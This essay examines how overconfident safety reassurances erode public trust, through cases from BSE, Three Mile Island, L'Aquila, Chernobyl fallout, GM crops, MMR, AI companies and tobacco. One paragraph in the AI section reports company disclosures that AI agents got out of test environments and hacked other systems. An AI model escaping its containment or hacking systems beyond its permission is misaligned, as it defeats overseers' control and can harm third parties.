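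Phillips nevertheless called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. The public felt betrayed in 1996, and the BSE Inquiry found that the earlier impression that BSE could not infect people was "a significant factor" in this. People also became less confident in what the government said about other risks. Parents who had kept serving beef because a minister said it was safe had relied on a confidence that the evidence never justified, so it hardly mattered to them that the minister had not lied.

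In the 2001 debate Brown described several habits that had kept the official view in place. Ministers had gone beyond what their officials advised, and scientists who disagreed tended to be derided. The government's scientific advisers did not always know how badly slaughterhouses were applying the rules, so their independent advice was sometimes based on incomplete facts. Brown also repeated Phillips's remark that the object of the government's presentation "was sedation". Brown was a Labour minister with an interest in making a Conservative government look bad, but the Conservatives largely accepted the findings. Their agriculture spokesman, Tim Yeo, apologised to the families, and John Major, who had been prime minister in 1996, said everyone involved must accept responsibility for the shortcomings.

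Yeo also quoted a passage in which the inquiry admitted that its lessons about communication drew on hindsight, and declined to criticise individuals for following the approach of the time. This is a fair qualification, since hardly anyone would remember Gummer's burger if BSE had turned out to be harmless to people. But the reassurance was stronger than the evidence justified in 1990, and a harmless outcome would not have changed that.

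### Reactors and everyday hazards

American regulators made a similar mistake with much more sophisticated science. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listed the ways a reactor accident could unfold. For example, a pipe might break, then a pump might fail to start, and then its backup might fail too. The team estimated a probability for each failure and combined them to calculate that a reactor's core had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting each year.

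The study's executive summary compared this danger with more familiar ones. An American's yearly chance of dying was about 1 in 4,000 from motor vehicles, 1 in 100,000 from air travel, 1 in 2 million from lightning and 1 in 5 billion from accidents at 100 nuclear reactors. The summary also gave a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people roughly the same chance as a meteorite strike that killed 1,000. These comparisons counted only early deaths, not the cancers that radiation might cause years later.

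The figures are also hard to compare because they rest on different kinds of evidence. The estimate for cars comes from counting tens of thousands of deaths every year. The one for reactors came from a model of accidents that had never happened, and it depended on the team having thought of every important way an accident could happen. The reactor estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but listing it in the same column as the car estimate makes the two look equally reliable.

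The commission asked outside experts led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. They reported in 1978 that its methods were a real advance. They could not say whether its risk estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that it greatly understated the margin of error. They also thought the executive summary, the only part most people would read, described the rest poorly. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

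Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. That morning the state's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, passed on the company's assurance that everything was under control. By the afternoon he had told reporters that the situation was more complex than the company had led officials to believe.

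One meltdown does not prove that the 1975 estimate was wrong. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then, so at the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of a meltdown somewhere was about 2%. The summary allowed for an error of a factor of five in its probabilities, which could raise that chance to about 10%. The study had also identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and both contributed to the accident. But someone who remembered only the comparison with meteorites would not have known this, and would reasonably conclude that the experts had been talking nonsense.

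### The glass of wine in L'Aquila

In early 2009 a long series of small tremors frightened people in the central Italian city of L'Aquila. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was making alarming predictions from radon gas measurements, a method that seismologists do not consider reliable. Italy's Civil Protection Department called its expert commission on major risks to a meeting in the city on 31 March. In a phone call that investigators recorded, the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, described the meeting as a media operation to calm people down.

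At the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule one out. The department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had already said in a television interview that the scientific community had told him there was no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy. When the interviewer asked whether people should relax with a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a Montepulciano. Seismologists do not accept his reasoning. A series of tremors makes a large earthquake more likely than usual, although the chance on any given day remains low.

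The earthquake came six days later, in the early hours of 6 April, and killed 309 people. Many families in L'Aquila traditionally spent the night outside after a strong tremor. Relatives of the dead said they had stayed in bed that night because of the reassurance, despite two noticeable shocks in the hours before. The anthropologist Antonello Ciccozzi testified that official statements had displaced the old habit. We can't know how many people would otherwise have gone outside.

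In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Prosecutors had argued that the experts assessed the risk carelessly and wrongly reassured people, though headlines around the world claimed that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later. The final outcome fits the facts fairly well, because the judges distinguished the experts who had said "unlikely" in a meeting from De Bernardinis, who had said "no danger" on television.

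### How "unlikely" becomes "safe"

In all three cases, experts reached an uncertain finding, and somebody turned it into a firmer public statement. This can happen without anyone deciding to mislead, because each person involved probably thinks they are only simplifying. For example, a committee writes that a risk appears remote on present evidence. An official summarising the report for a minister drops "on present evidence", and the minister, who has ten seconds on the evening news and is worried about a panic, says "safe".

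In the beef case, officials also failed to announce that their assessment had changed. A firm statement makes this failure more likely. Officials who have said that a risk is probably small can later say it looks somewhat larger without shocking many people, but if they have said "safe", any change sounds like an admission of error. They are then tempted to wait for better evidence, and the admission gets more embarrassing the longer they wait. The American regulators did correct themselves before the accident, but in a technical policy statement that few lay people can have noticed. In L'Aquila, officials had only six days to correct anything.

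Then comes a failure that everyone can see. A simple calculation suggests why firm wording makes it so damaging. Suppose a listener thinks that an agency is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careless agency's reassurances turn out to be wrong 30% of the time, however it words them. A careful one fits its words to its evidence, so it is wrong 10% of the time when it says "probably safe" and 1% of the time when it says "safe". If both kinds of agency use each phrase equally often, Bayes' rule gives the listener's new estimate of the chance that this agency is careful:

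| Statement | If it turns out right | If it turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably safe" | 56% | 25% |
| "Safe" | 59% | 3% |

The agency gains three percentage points from the firmer statement when it turns out right and loses 22 when it turns out wrong. The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever careful agencies reserve strong words for strong evidence. It also helps explain why officials keep making the mistake. Most products are safe, so firm reassurances usually turn out right, and an official may spend a whole career without seeing the loss.

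### Was it just the harm?

A simpler explanation is that people lost trust because something terrible happened. A fatal brain disease would make people angry with the government no matter what ministers had said about it. The inquiry's finding that the public felt betrayed does not settle the matter, because Phillips could not observe how people would have reacted if ministers had been more careful.

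Three Mile Island is some evidence against the simple explanation that people lose trust because of physical harm, since the accident did so little. The average radiation dose to people nearby was less than a chest X-ray, and a presidential commission concluded that the main health effect was mental stress. Yet in CBS News polls, approval of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% just after the accident. These polls measured support for nuclear power rather than trust in experts, however, and other things may have contributed to the drop. The accident was frightening, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear cover-up, had opened 12 days before it.

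Germany offers a better comparison. Its government had long maintained that German cattle were free of BSE. In November 2000 vets confirmed the disease in a cow born in the country. Beef sales collapsed, and by January the health and agriculture ministers had both resigned. The British deaths contributed to the alarm, since Germans knew by then what the disease could do. But a false assurance about cattle was enough to force both ministers out, even though nobody in Germany has ever developed variant CJD.

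The earthquake that killed 299 people in and around Amatrice in August 2016 is also a useful comparison, because no seismologist had reassured the public beforehand. Amatrice is about 40 km from L'Aquila, and the two earthquakes killed almost the same number of people. After the Amatrice earthquake, prosecutors pursued people responsible for buildings that had collapsed, and no seismologist stood trial for calming the public. Prosecutions are a crude measure of distrust, but people directed their anger at different targets after the two earthquakes.

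The most direct test is *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux et al., 2022), an experiment in which 328 British adults read a government announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked. Half read a version that sounded certain, and half read one that admitted uncertainty. Everyone then read the same conflicting information about the vaccine's effectiveness. Trust in the government and willingness to be vaccinated fell further among those who had read the certain version. Similarly, *When evidence changes* (Dries et al., 2024) found that people judged the source of a scientific claim less harshly after a reversal if the source had mentioned uncertainty at the start.

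Participants in these experiments only read about a disappointment, which is very different from losing a child. Real harm must matter a great deal, if only because it determines whether anyone goes back to check what the experts said. But the evidence suggests that overconfidence does damage beyond what the harm itself causes.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

British officials feared that if they talked about uncertainty, people would panic or stop listening. If they were right, admitting uncertainty would have done harm every day, while overconfident reassurance does harm only when it turns out to be wrong.

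*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, on whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. One ran on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming, presented as a single figure, a figure with a numerical range, or a figure with a verbal warning that the true number might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning was in words. This may be because a range shows that someone has measured the uncertainty.

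These were mostly statistics that no reader had to act on. Earlier work on health risks was less encouraging. Johnson and Slovic (1995), in *Presenting uncertainty in health risk assessment*, found that when an environmental agency gave a range of risk estimates, some people took this as a sign of honesty and some as a sign of incompetence, so an agency could gain trust in its integrity while losing trust in its ability. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) found that admitting to a margin of error usually did no harm and sometimes helped, while reports that experts disagreed tended to have negative effects.

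In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr and colleagues (2022) came closest to testing the choice that ministers faced. They gave people in Britain either a persuasive message or a balanced one, which set out benefits, risks and gaps in the evidence. People found the two equally trustworthy on COVID-19 vaccines but trusted the balanced message more on nuclear power. On both subjects, those who had started out neutral or hostile trusted the balanced message more. But people who read the persuasive message on nuclear power ended up supporting nuclear power more strongly than those who read the balanced one, even though they trusted the message less.

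Given that last result, a minister who wants people to keep buying beef this month may do better with a slogan than with candour. Candour offers protection later, if the evidence changes, but a minister who expects to have moved to another department by then has little reason to be candid.

The government could have been candid in 1990 without being alarming. It could have said that people probably could not catch BSE, that this judgement was based on a different disease, and that slaughterhouses were removing the riskiest parts in case the judgement was wrong. It could have added that cases in other species would make it reconsider. People would then have expected the government to revise its view when the cat died.

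### What AI companies say about safety

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in separate state courts, following a suit by Florida in June. The states allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that they also allege the chatbot reinforces users' delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violent attacks.

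OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading" protections for young users and that "no system can be perfect". The courts have not yet decided who is right, and the attorneys general are politicians who may gain from a popular lawsuit. They are suing under consumer protection laws, which in many states forbid giving customers a misleading impression, whether or not the seller meant to deceive. A finding like the one that cleared British ministers of lying would therefore not be a complete defence for a company in those states.

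The claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers, like the claim that beef was safe, depends on precautions working. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, with stronger protections on subjects such as suicide and sexual conversations. According to Fortune, the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported in October that some of these protections don't work as intended. A parent who has heard only that the teenage version is safe is in roughly the position of a shopper in 1990 who had heard that beef was safe and knew nothing about spinal cord. That parent may also supervise less, just as slaughterhouse workers took less care.

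Precautions inside the laboratory have failed too. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters report on European plans to investigate both companies. Disclosing this was better than hiding it, and the experiments on nuclear managers suggest that people are fairly forgiving of a mistake that managers admit. But OpenAI also said, according to Fortune, that its continuing review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July incident. That finding depends on how many records the company has searched and how good it is at recognising trouble. As people repeat it, it easily becomes the much stronger claim that nothing similar has happened, which one more discovery would disprove.

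Most Americans already distrust the leaders of AI companies, which makes these companies different from the British government of 1990. People cannot feel betrayed by a reassurance they never believed, so a failure may only confirm what they already thought. Those who did rely on the company are likely to feel most betrayed, such as parents who let a child use the chatbot because it came with safeguards. Polls about chief executives would be slow to detect this, because these parents are a small part of any national sample.

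## What happens when experts treat public concern as ignorance?

Officials who meet resistance to a new technology often assume that people distrust it because they don't know enough science. Social scientists call this assumption the *deficit model*. It implies that experts should respond to distrust by teaching, but if the model is wrong, teaching will not address people's concerns.

There is some evidence that public concern comes from ignorance. In *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008), Allum and colleagues pooled 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that knowing more science was weakly associated with viewing it more favourably. On AI the link may run the other way, since the Americans who claimed to know most about AI in March 2026 were also the most likely to be very concerned. Surveys like these reveal little about what sceptics are thinking, so researchers have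 had to talk to them to find out.

### Sheep farming after Chernobyl

In the first week of May 1986, days after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, thunderstorms dropped radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria, Wales and Scotland. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), by the sociologist Brian Wynne, draws on long interviews with Cumbrian sheep farmers about the scientific advice that followed.

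Government scientists first said the fallout would have no effect. On 20 June ministers banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and scientists confidently predicted the ban would last three weeks.

This prediction was reasonable if the lambs ate no more caesium. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains that a lamb loses about half its caesium every 12 days, so the level would fall by a factor of 2^(21/12), or about 3.4, over 21 days. In May the agriculture ministry had found Cumbrian lamb with 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), against a legal limit of 1,000. With no further intake, a lamb at that level would drop below the limit in about a week.

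The hill lambs did eat more caesium. The scientists had relied on research into lowland clay soils, which bind caesium so tightly that plants cannot take it up. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, caesium stays loose, so roots drew it up into the new grass and the lambs ate it again. On 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely. The restrictions had initially covered about 9,000 farms and 4 million sheep, a fifth of the British flock. The last of them ended on 1 June 2012, after 26 years.

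The farmers knew less about caesium than the scientists did, but the official science that June was wrong. A farmer who had taken a course in it would have come away confident in the wrong answer.

Farmers also knew things the scientists needed to know. Officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer, but hill farms have very little valley grass, and a full flock would have stripped it within days. Some farmers followed advice to wait for contamination to fall before selling. It did not fall, and they lost their compensation because they had not sold in time.

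In another case, scientists wanted to test whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would decontaminate the pasture. They spread a different amount on each plot and fenced sheep in. The farmers pointed out that these sheep were used to roaming open hillsides and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiment because of the problem the farmers had described.

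The farmers were most suspicious about where the caesium had come from. The most contaminated area lay close to Sellafield, a nuclear complex formerly called Windscale, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957 and burned for days. Farmers nearby had poured away contaminated milk for weeks, and the authorities had kept much of the story secret for decades. When Wynne's team asked farmers why they doubted that the caesium came from Chernobyl, many started talking about 1957. The interviewers at first thought the farmers had not answered the question, then realised that they were doubtful because the people now vouching for Sellafield belonged to institutions that had misled the area before.

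Scientists had a good technical reply, based on the ratio of two forms of caesium that decay at different speeds. Fresh Chernobyl fallout contained about twice as much caesium-137 as caesium-134, while older material from Sellafield contained about ten times as much. They presented this ratio as conclusive evidence that the caesium came from Chernobyl. Later they admitted that only about half of it had, and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

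So the farmers were right that the official account was too simple, though this does not prove their theory that Sellafield had been steadily contaminating the hills. Many also accused the scientists of knowing all along that the ban would last for years, but the mistake about soil makes that unlikely. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had understood the problem at the time and that the government had ignored them, which suggests a failure to listen more than a conspiracy.

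Few farmers voiced their suspicions in public. They had relatives and neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and some felt they could not argue with experts. Wynne points out that an attitude survey would probably have recorded them as "don't knows". The hostility of 1986 would have surprised officials who took the earlier silence for trust, although the doubts were decades old.

Some scientists did earn the farmers' trust. Nisbet reports that researchers from the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, who lived in the area, became known for speaking plainly and being independent, although their visits exposed how uncertain the science was. Farmers helped monitoring teams measure their sheep and discussed the results with them. Throughout, the farmers continued to distrust central government. Even after learning a good deal about radiation, they still judged each institution by how it had treated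 them.

### Genetically modified crops in five countries

Sheep farmers are specialists whose livelihoods were at stake, so they may be a poor guide to how everyone else thinks. In *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (PABE), Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001) studied people with no special connection to genetically modified (GM) crops. They recruited 55 groups of ordinary citizens in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain in 1998 and 1999. Each group of 6 to 11 people discussed GM crops for two hours, and some groups met twice. The researchers deliberately gave them little information because they wanted to hear what people would bring to the subject themselves.

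The team also interviewed at least 20 people in each country who worked on GM crops or campaigned about them, including company staff, regulators, scientists and environmentalists. The team asked them what they thought the public believed, and identified ten common "myths" about the public. The table compares five of these myths with what the groups said.

| What insiders believed | What people in the groups said |
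|---|---|
| The main problem is ignorance of the science | They knew little genetics, but their main worries did not depend on mistakes about it |
| People are either for or against GM crops | Most saw both good and bad in them |
| BSE caused the distrust of regulators | They thought BSE showed how regulators normally behave |
| The public demands zero risk | They took uncertainty for granted and objected when officials denied it |
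| People want labels so that they can choose what to eat | They also wanted labels so that they could boycott companies, and so that someone could trace and withdraw a harmful product |

Marris and colleagues list twelve key questions the groups raised. People asked why anyone needed GM crops, who would benefit and who had decided to develop them. They also asked whether regulators were strong enough to stand up to large companies, whether anyone would follow the rules on a real farm, and who would be responsible if something went wrong. None of the questions is about how genetic modification works, so explaining the science would not have answered them.

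People used factual knowledge from everyday life. They knew that bees fly from field to field, so they doubted that modified genes would stay where farmers planted the crops. They had heard of pests becoming resistant to pesticides and asked how long it would take pests to become resistant to a crop bred to kill them. Some asked what would happen to harmless insects that fed on the same plants. Early official assessments had left out several of these questions, and regulators took them up only after the public controversy began.

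The groups were less critical of GM medicines than of GM food, partly because a medicine might save their own lives. They also believed that regulators tested medicines more strictly and kept watching for problems after the launch. Doctors explain a medicine's drawbacks, and the leaflet lists its side effects. People took this open admission of possible harm as a sign that someone was managing it, whereas officials had simply told them that GM food was safe.

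Researchers can't estimate from 55 focus groups of volunteers what share of Europeans hold a view, or how strongly past scandals affect trust. Someone who dislikes GM food for another reason might bring up BSE because it makes a respectable argument. To test whether a regulator's record affects trust, researchers would have to vary what people know about that record and see whether their trust changes. The researchers' own views could also have influenced the findings, since Wynne, who helped design the study, had argued for years that distrust comes from how institutions behave.

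The groups gave very similar answers across five countries with very different levels of public controversy, which makes it harder to attribute those answers to the press in any one country. But all five teams used the same discussion guide, which might explain some of the similarity. PABE is good evidence that people had these questions and that insiders had overlooked them, but it doesn't show how much a good answer would have increased trust.

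### A citizens' board in Cambridge

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave people like those in the PABE groups some power. Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had themselves warned about the risks of this work, and in 1974 many had agreed to postpone the riskiest experiments. By June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had issued safety rules that graded laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4. Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory.

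The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had long picked fights with Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking, but he also had a serious point. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that Harvard had advertised its public meeting in a local paper's classified section without mentioning recombinant DNA. Vellucci held two hearings before packed audiences. He warned that something like a Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory, and asked why anyone would do such work in one of the country's most crowded cities. On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month pause on the riskier experiments, as reported in Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and asked for a review board.

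The city manager, James Sullivan, rejected two obvious designs for the board in the letter that set it up (City of Cambridge, 1976). He thought a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would spend its time fighting over the neutral members. He also decided against a panel of biologists, because biologists were the ones who disagreed and he doubted he could find any without a fixed view. Instead he chose nine residents, none of whom had done research in biology. They included a nun who helped to run a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor who was now a businessman, a public health nurse and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. The board was not perfectly neutral, because one member, the Tufts University academic Sheldon Krimsky, had ties to Science for the People, a group critical of the research.

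Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research in Cambridge might harm the city's public health. He also gave it the power to hire consultants and demand reports and laboratory plans from the universities. The members met twice a week for about four months, as Cambridge Day (2026) recounts, and ran the proceedings like a jury. They heard both sides and, according to *A Controversy On Tape*, cross-examined the experts.

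They agreed unanimously that the research should go ahead under the NIH rules, with some extra precautions. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) turned these into law. All P3 experiments had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Universities had to train their staff, investigate unusual illnesses among them and put a local resident on each internal safety committee. A permanent city committee would inspect laboratories, and violations carried fines of $200 a day. The city also banned the most hazardous experiments.

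In August, when Sullivan named the board, Vellucci said that he wanted "a 100 per cent guarantee" of safety before he would vote for the research, according to Cramer in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*. Nobody gave him one, but he still voted for the ordinance, which the council passed by nine votes to none. An official who had taken his demand literally would have given up on persuading him.

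Scientists on both sides respected the result. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that the biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, praised the board's sober judgement. Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed, though he thought the rule about weakened bacteria was stricter than necessary.

This is only one case, and it turned out well for reasons the board did not control. Cambridge Day notes that no known public health crisis has resulted from recombinant DNA anywhere since. If an infection had escaped in 1980, people might now remember the board as nine amateurs who were persuaded by clever professors. The city later attracted a large biotechnology industry, and Scheffler argues that clear local rules helped because firms and their lenders knew what was required. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have drawn many of these firms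 anyway.

The case counts against the idea that lay people cannot handle technical evidence. The members learned a lot of biology, so in one sense they filled a deficit in their knowledge. But they chose what to ask and whom to call, and they had the power to say no at the end.

### When the public is wrong

Parents in Britain had good reasons to question official reassurance in the late 1990s, but many of them reached a false conclusion about the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. In February 1998 the doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children with bowel disease and developmental problems, mostly autism. In eight cases, the child's parents or doctor linked the problems to the vaccine. Wakefield told a press conference that children should have the three vaccines separately. The share of young children in England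 who had received MMR fell from 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04.

The MMR vaccine does not cause autism. A 2002 Danish study of more than 537,000 children found no higher rate of autism among those who received it. *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper in 2010, and he lost his licence to practise medicine in Britain. By 2008 measles was again spreading continuously in England and Wales, 14 years after health officials stopped its local transmission.

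Many parents of autistic children were sure they had seen a healthy toddler begin to lose words after the injection. Children in Britain have their first dose soon after their first birthday, and parents often notice the first signs of autism in the following year. Among hundreds of thousands of vaccinated children, some will show their first signs within days of the injection by chance. One family can't tell this coincidence from a cause, however closely they watch their child, because that takes a study comparing vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones.

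The deficit model explains more here than it did in Cumbria, since a parent who understood this comparison would have had much less reason to worry. But parents had other reasons for doubt. The alarm began with a doctor writing in a leading medical journal. The government was asking for trust two years after admitting that BSE had probably infected people, and in December 2001 the prime minister, Tony Blair, refused to say whether his baby son had had the vaccine. Parents who wondered what he was hiding were questioning his honesty, which statistics could not settle.

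### Whose experience counts?

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the Cardiff University sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans examined when experts should defer to people without qualifications. They argued that Wynne's farmers were uncertified experts rather than lay people, because they had spent their lives learning how sheep behave on those hills. The case for listening to them about sheep is the same as for any other specialist, and it doesn't extend to the general public.

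Collins and Evans distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work of a field, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk competently with those who do it. The farmers had contributory expertise in hill farming but none in measuring caesium. Parents know their own children better than any doctor does, but this does not make them experts in what causes autism. By the end of their four months, the members of the Cambridge board probably had some interactional expertise, because they could question biologists usefully even though they could not run an experiment.

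Wynne replied in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) that this scheme lets experts decide in advance what the issue is. Collins and Evans ask who is competent to answer a technical question, but many public disputes are about which question to ask. Ecologists can assess whether a GM crop will harm butterflies, but a geneticist has no special authority on whether anyone needs the crop or who should pay if it fails, because those are not technical questions.

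Both sides have a point, and splitting a concern into its parts helps show who can answer each one. For example, a parent might say, "I don't trust this vaccine, because they told us beef was safe." Researchers can investigate whether the vaccine causes harm, and the parent's opinion carries little weight on that question. The official record can settle whether the government misled people about beef, and the parent is largely right that it did. The parent's inference from beef to vaccines is reasonable but weak, since an institution that was wrong about beef can still be right about vaccines.

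Respecting a concern therefore means finding out what it is, checking any factual part of it, and publishing the answer even if it is embarrassing. If people have asked who is responsible, someone has to tell them. Experts can respect a concern without agreeing with it or pretending that a settled scientific question is still open. The Danish researchers took parents' fears seriously enough to examine the records of half a million children, then reported that the fears were wrong. The Cambridge board likewise heard Vellucci's warnings before it approved the research.

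### Concerns about AI

A call-centre worker may know which complaints a chatbot handles badly, but cannot judge from this whether a model would deceive its testers, just as a farmer could not measure caesium by looking at a sheep. Anyone can still ask the questions that came up in the PABE groups, such as who decided to build these systems and who will answer for the harm. A lab that responds by explaining how language models work leaves those questions unanswered, which was also the mistake of the DNA leaflet.

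Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues want the public to press for AI regulation, so in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) they tested which concerns about AI move people most. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. A message's score depended on how often people made each of those choices.

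Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about extinction came last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Three messages are weak evidence about a whole theme, since one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average.

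The method forces people to choose, so a low score for a theme doesn't mean they don't care about it. Someone who would sign a petition on all six themes still has to call one the least compelling. This is how extinction can come last even though most Americans say they are concerned about AI's threat to human survival. Participants also didn't have to sign or do anything. In the team's focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected this to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain, so the most compelling message may not produce the most action. The test also predates the security breaches of summer 2026, which may have made talk of losing control feel less remote.

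People who reassure the public about AI sometimes treat the concern about jobs as a simple error. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that "hysterical fear and paranoia" ran through the public conversation. He attributed the fear of mass unemployment to the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work. He may be right that the total number of jobs won't fall, but Trippenbach and colleagues found that people often talked about respect and being replaceable. A fifty-year-old translator who loses her trade to a machine isn't wrong about the total amount of work, and it is little comfort to her that somebody else will find a job in a new industry.

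Those who warn about AI can be just as dismissive. In May 2023, CNN asked Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just left Google to speak about the technology's dangers, about former colleagues who had raised other concerns about AI. He replied that their concerns were not as "existentially serious" as machines taking over. Extinction would be worse than a biased hiring program, but someone rejected by that program may conclude that her problem does not count, and then have little patience for Hinton's warnings.

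Trippenbach and colleagues repeat the mistake of the deficit model, but with a lack of psychological capacity in place of a lack of knowledge. They argue that years of warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers they have never experienced. Much of the population, they suggest, "may be constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message. They give little attention to the possibility that people have understood the warning and doubt it, or believe it and see nothing useful they could do.

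Their own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries points to other explanations. It found that 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. People described AI as something that happens to them. Someone who feels this way might ignore a petition about extinction because they expect nobody in power to read it.

The proposed remedy is to campaign on jobs and children to create political demand for measures that would reduce AI's risks in general. This at least starts from what people care about. But when biotechnology companies promoted GM crops as a way to feed the hungry, the PABE groups saw a marketing ploy, even though they approved of the aim. Parents who joined a campaign about chatbots and teenagers might feel the same way if they found out that its organisers were mainly worried about extinction. The organisers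 could avoid this by being open about their larger fear from the start, and by backing measures that would protect teenagers even if that fear turned out to be wrong.

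## When does a financial interest make a safety claim hard to believe?

In December 1953 the heads of the biggest American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to decide how to respond to research on smoking and lung cancer. Researchers had published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking caused the disease, and newspapers were now reporting that tobacco tar gave mice tumours. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024) recounts how the public relations adviser John Hill persuaded the companies that funding science would serve them better than shunning it. People had reason to doubt what cigarette companies said about their own product, so the companies needed scientists to speak for them.

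### The Frank Statement

On 4 January 1954, the tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. It targeted an estimated 43 million Americans, according to an archived note titled *Jan. 4, 1954*. The companies said they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They also announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee and promised that a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" would lead its research, with a board of advisers who had no stake in the industry.

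The committee had real scientists. Its first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a geneticist who had once run the country's main cancer charity. But Hill's firm, Hill & Knowlton, ran the committee, whose offices were one floor below the firm's own in the Empire State Building, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

Over the next four decades the committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, gave university scientists hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of their research was competent, but little of it could have shown whether smoking caused cancer, because the committee favoured subjects such as heredity and the basic biology of tumours. Someone who checked one of these papers might have found nothing wrong with it, since the bias was in the choice of questions. Whenever a new study linked smoking to disease, the companies could reply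 that scientists were still looking into it. Someone at Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 internal memo.

In 1958, eight years after the main studies, only 44% of Americans told Gallup they believed smoking caused cancer. By 1968, four years after the US surgeon general confirmed the link, 78% did. Many smokers didn't want to believe it, so the tobacco industry's campaign does not explain all of the doubt. But the slow change in opinion suggests that a speaker with a large financial interest can reassure people for years if the reassurance seems to come from scientists.

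The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public for decades, and she called the committee "a sophisticated public relations vehicle", TobaccoTactics reports. A 1998 settlement with US states had already closed the council and two similar bodies. Kessler barred the companies from recreating them, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

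The case affected trust in other industries because the cigarette companies had copied the features that normally make research believable, such as university laboratories and distinguished advisers. People who know this history have less reason to take those features as proof of independence. Other industries used similar methods, and sometimes the same people. Robert Hockett, the first scientific director of a research foundation that sugar companies set up in 1943, moved to the tobacco committee in 1954, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

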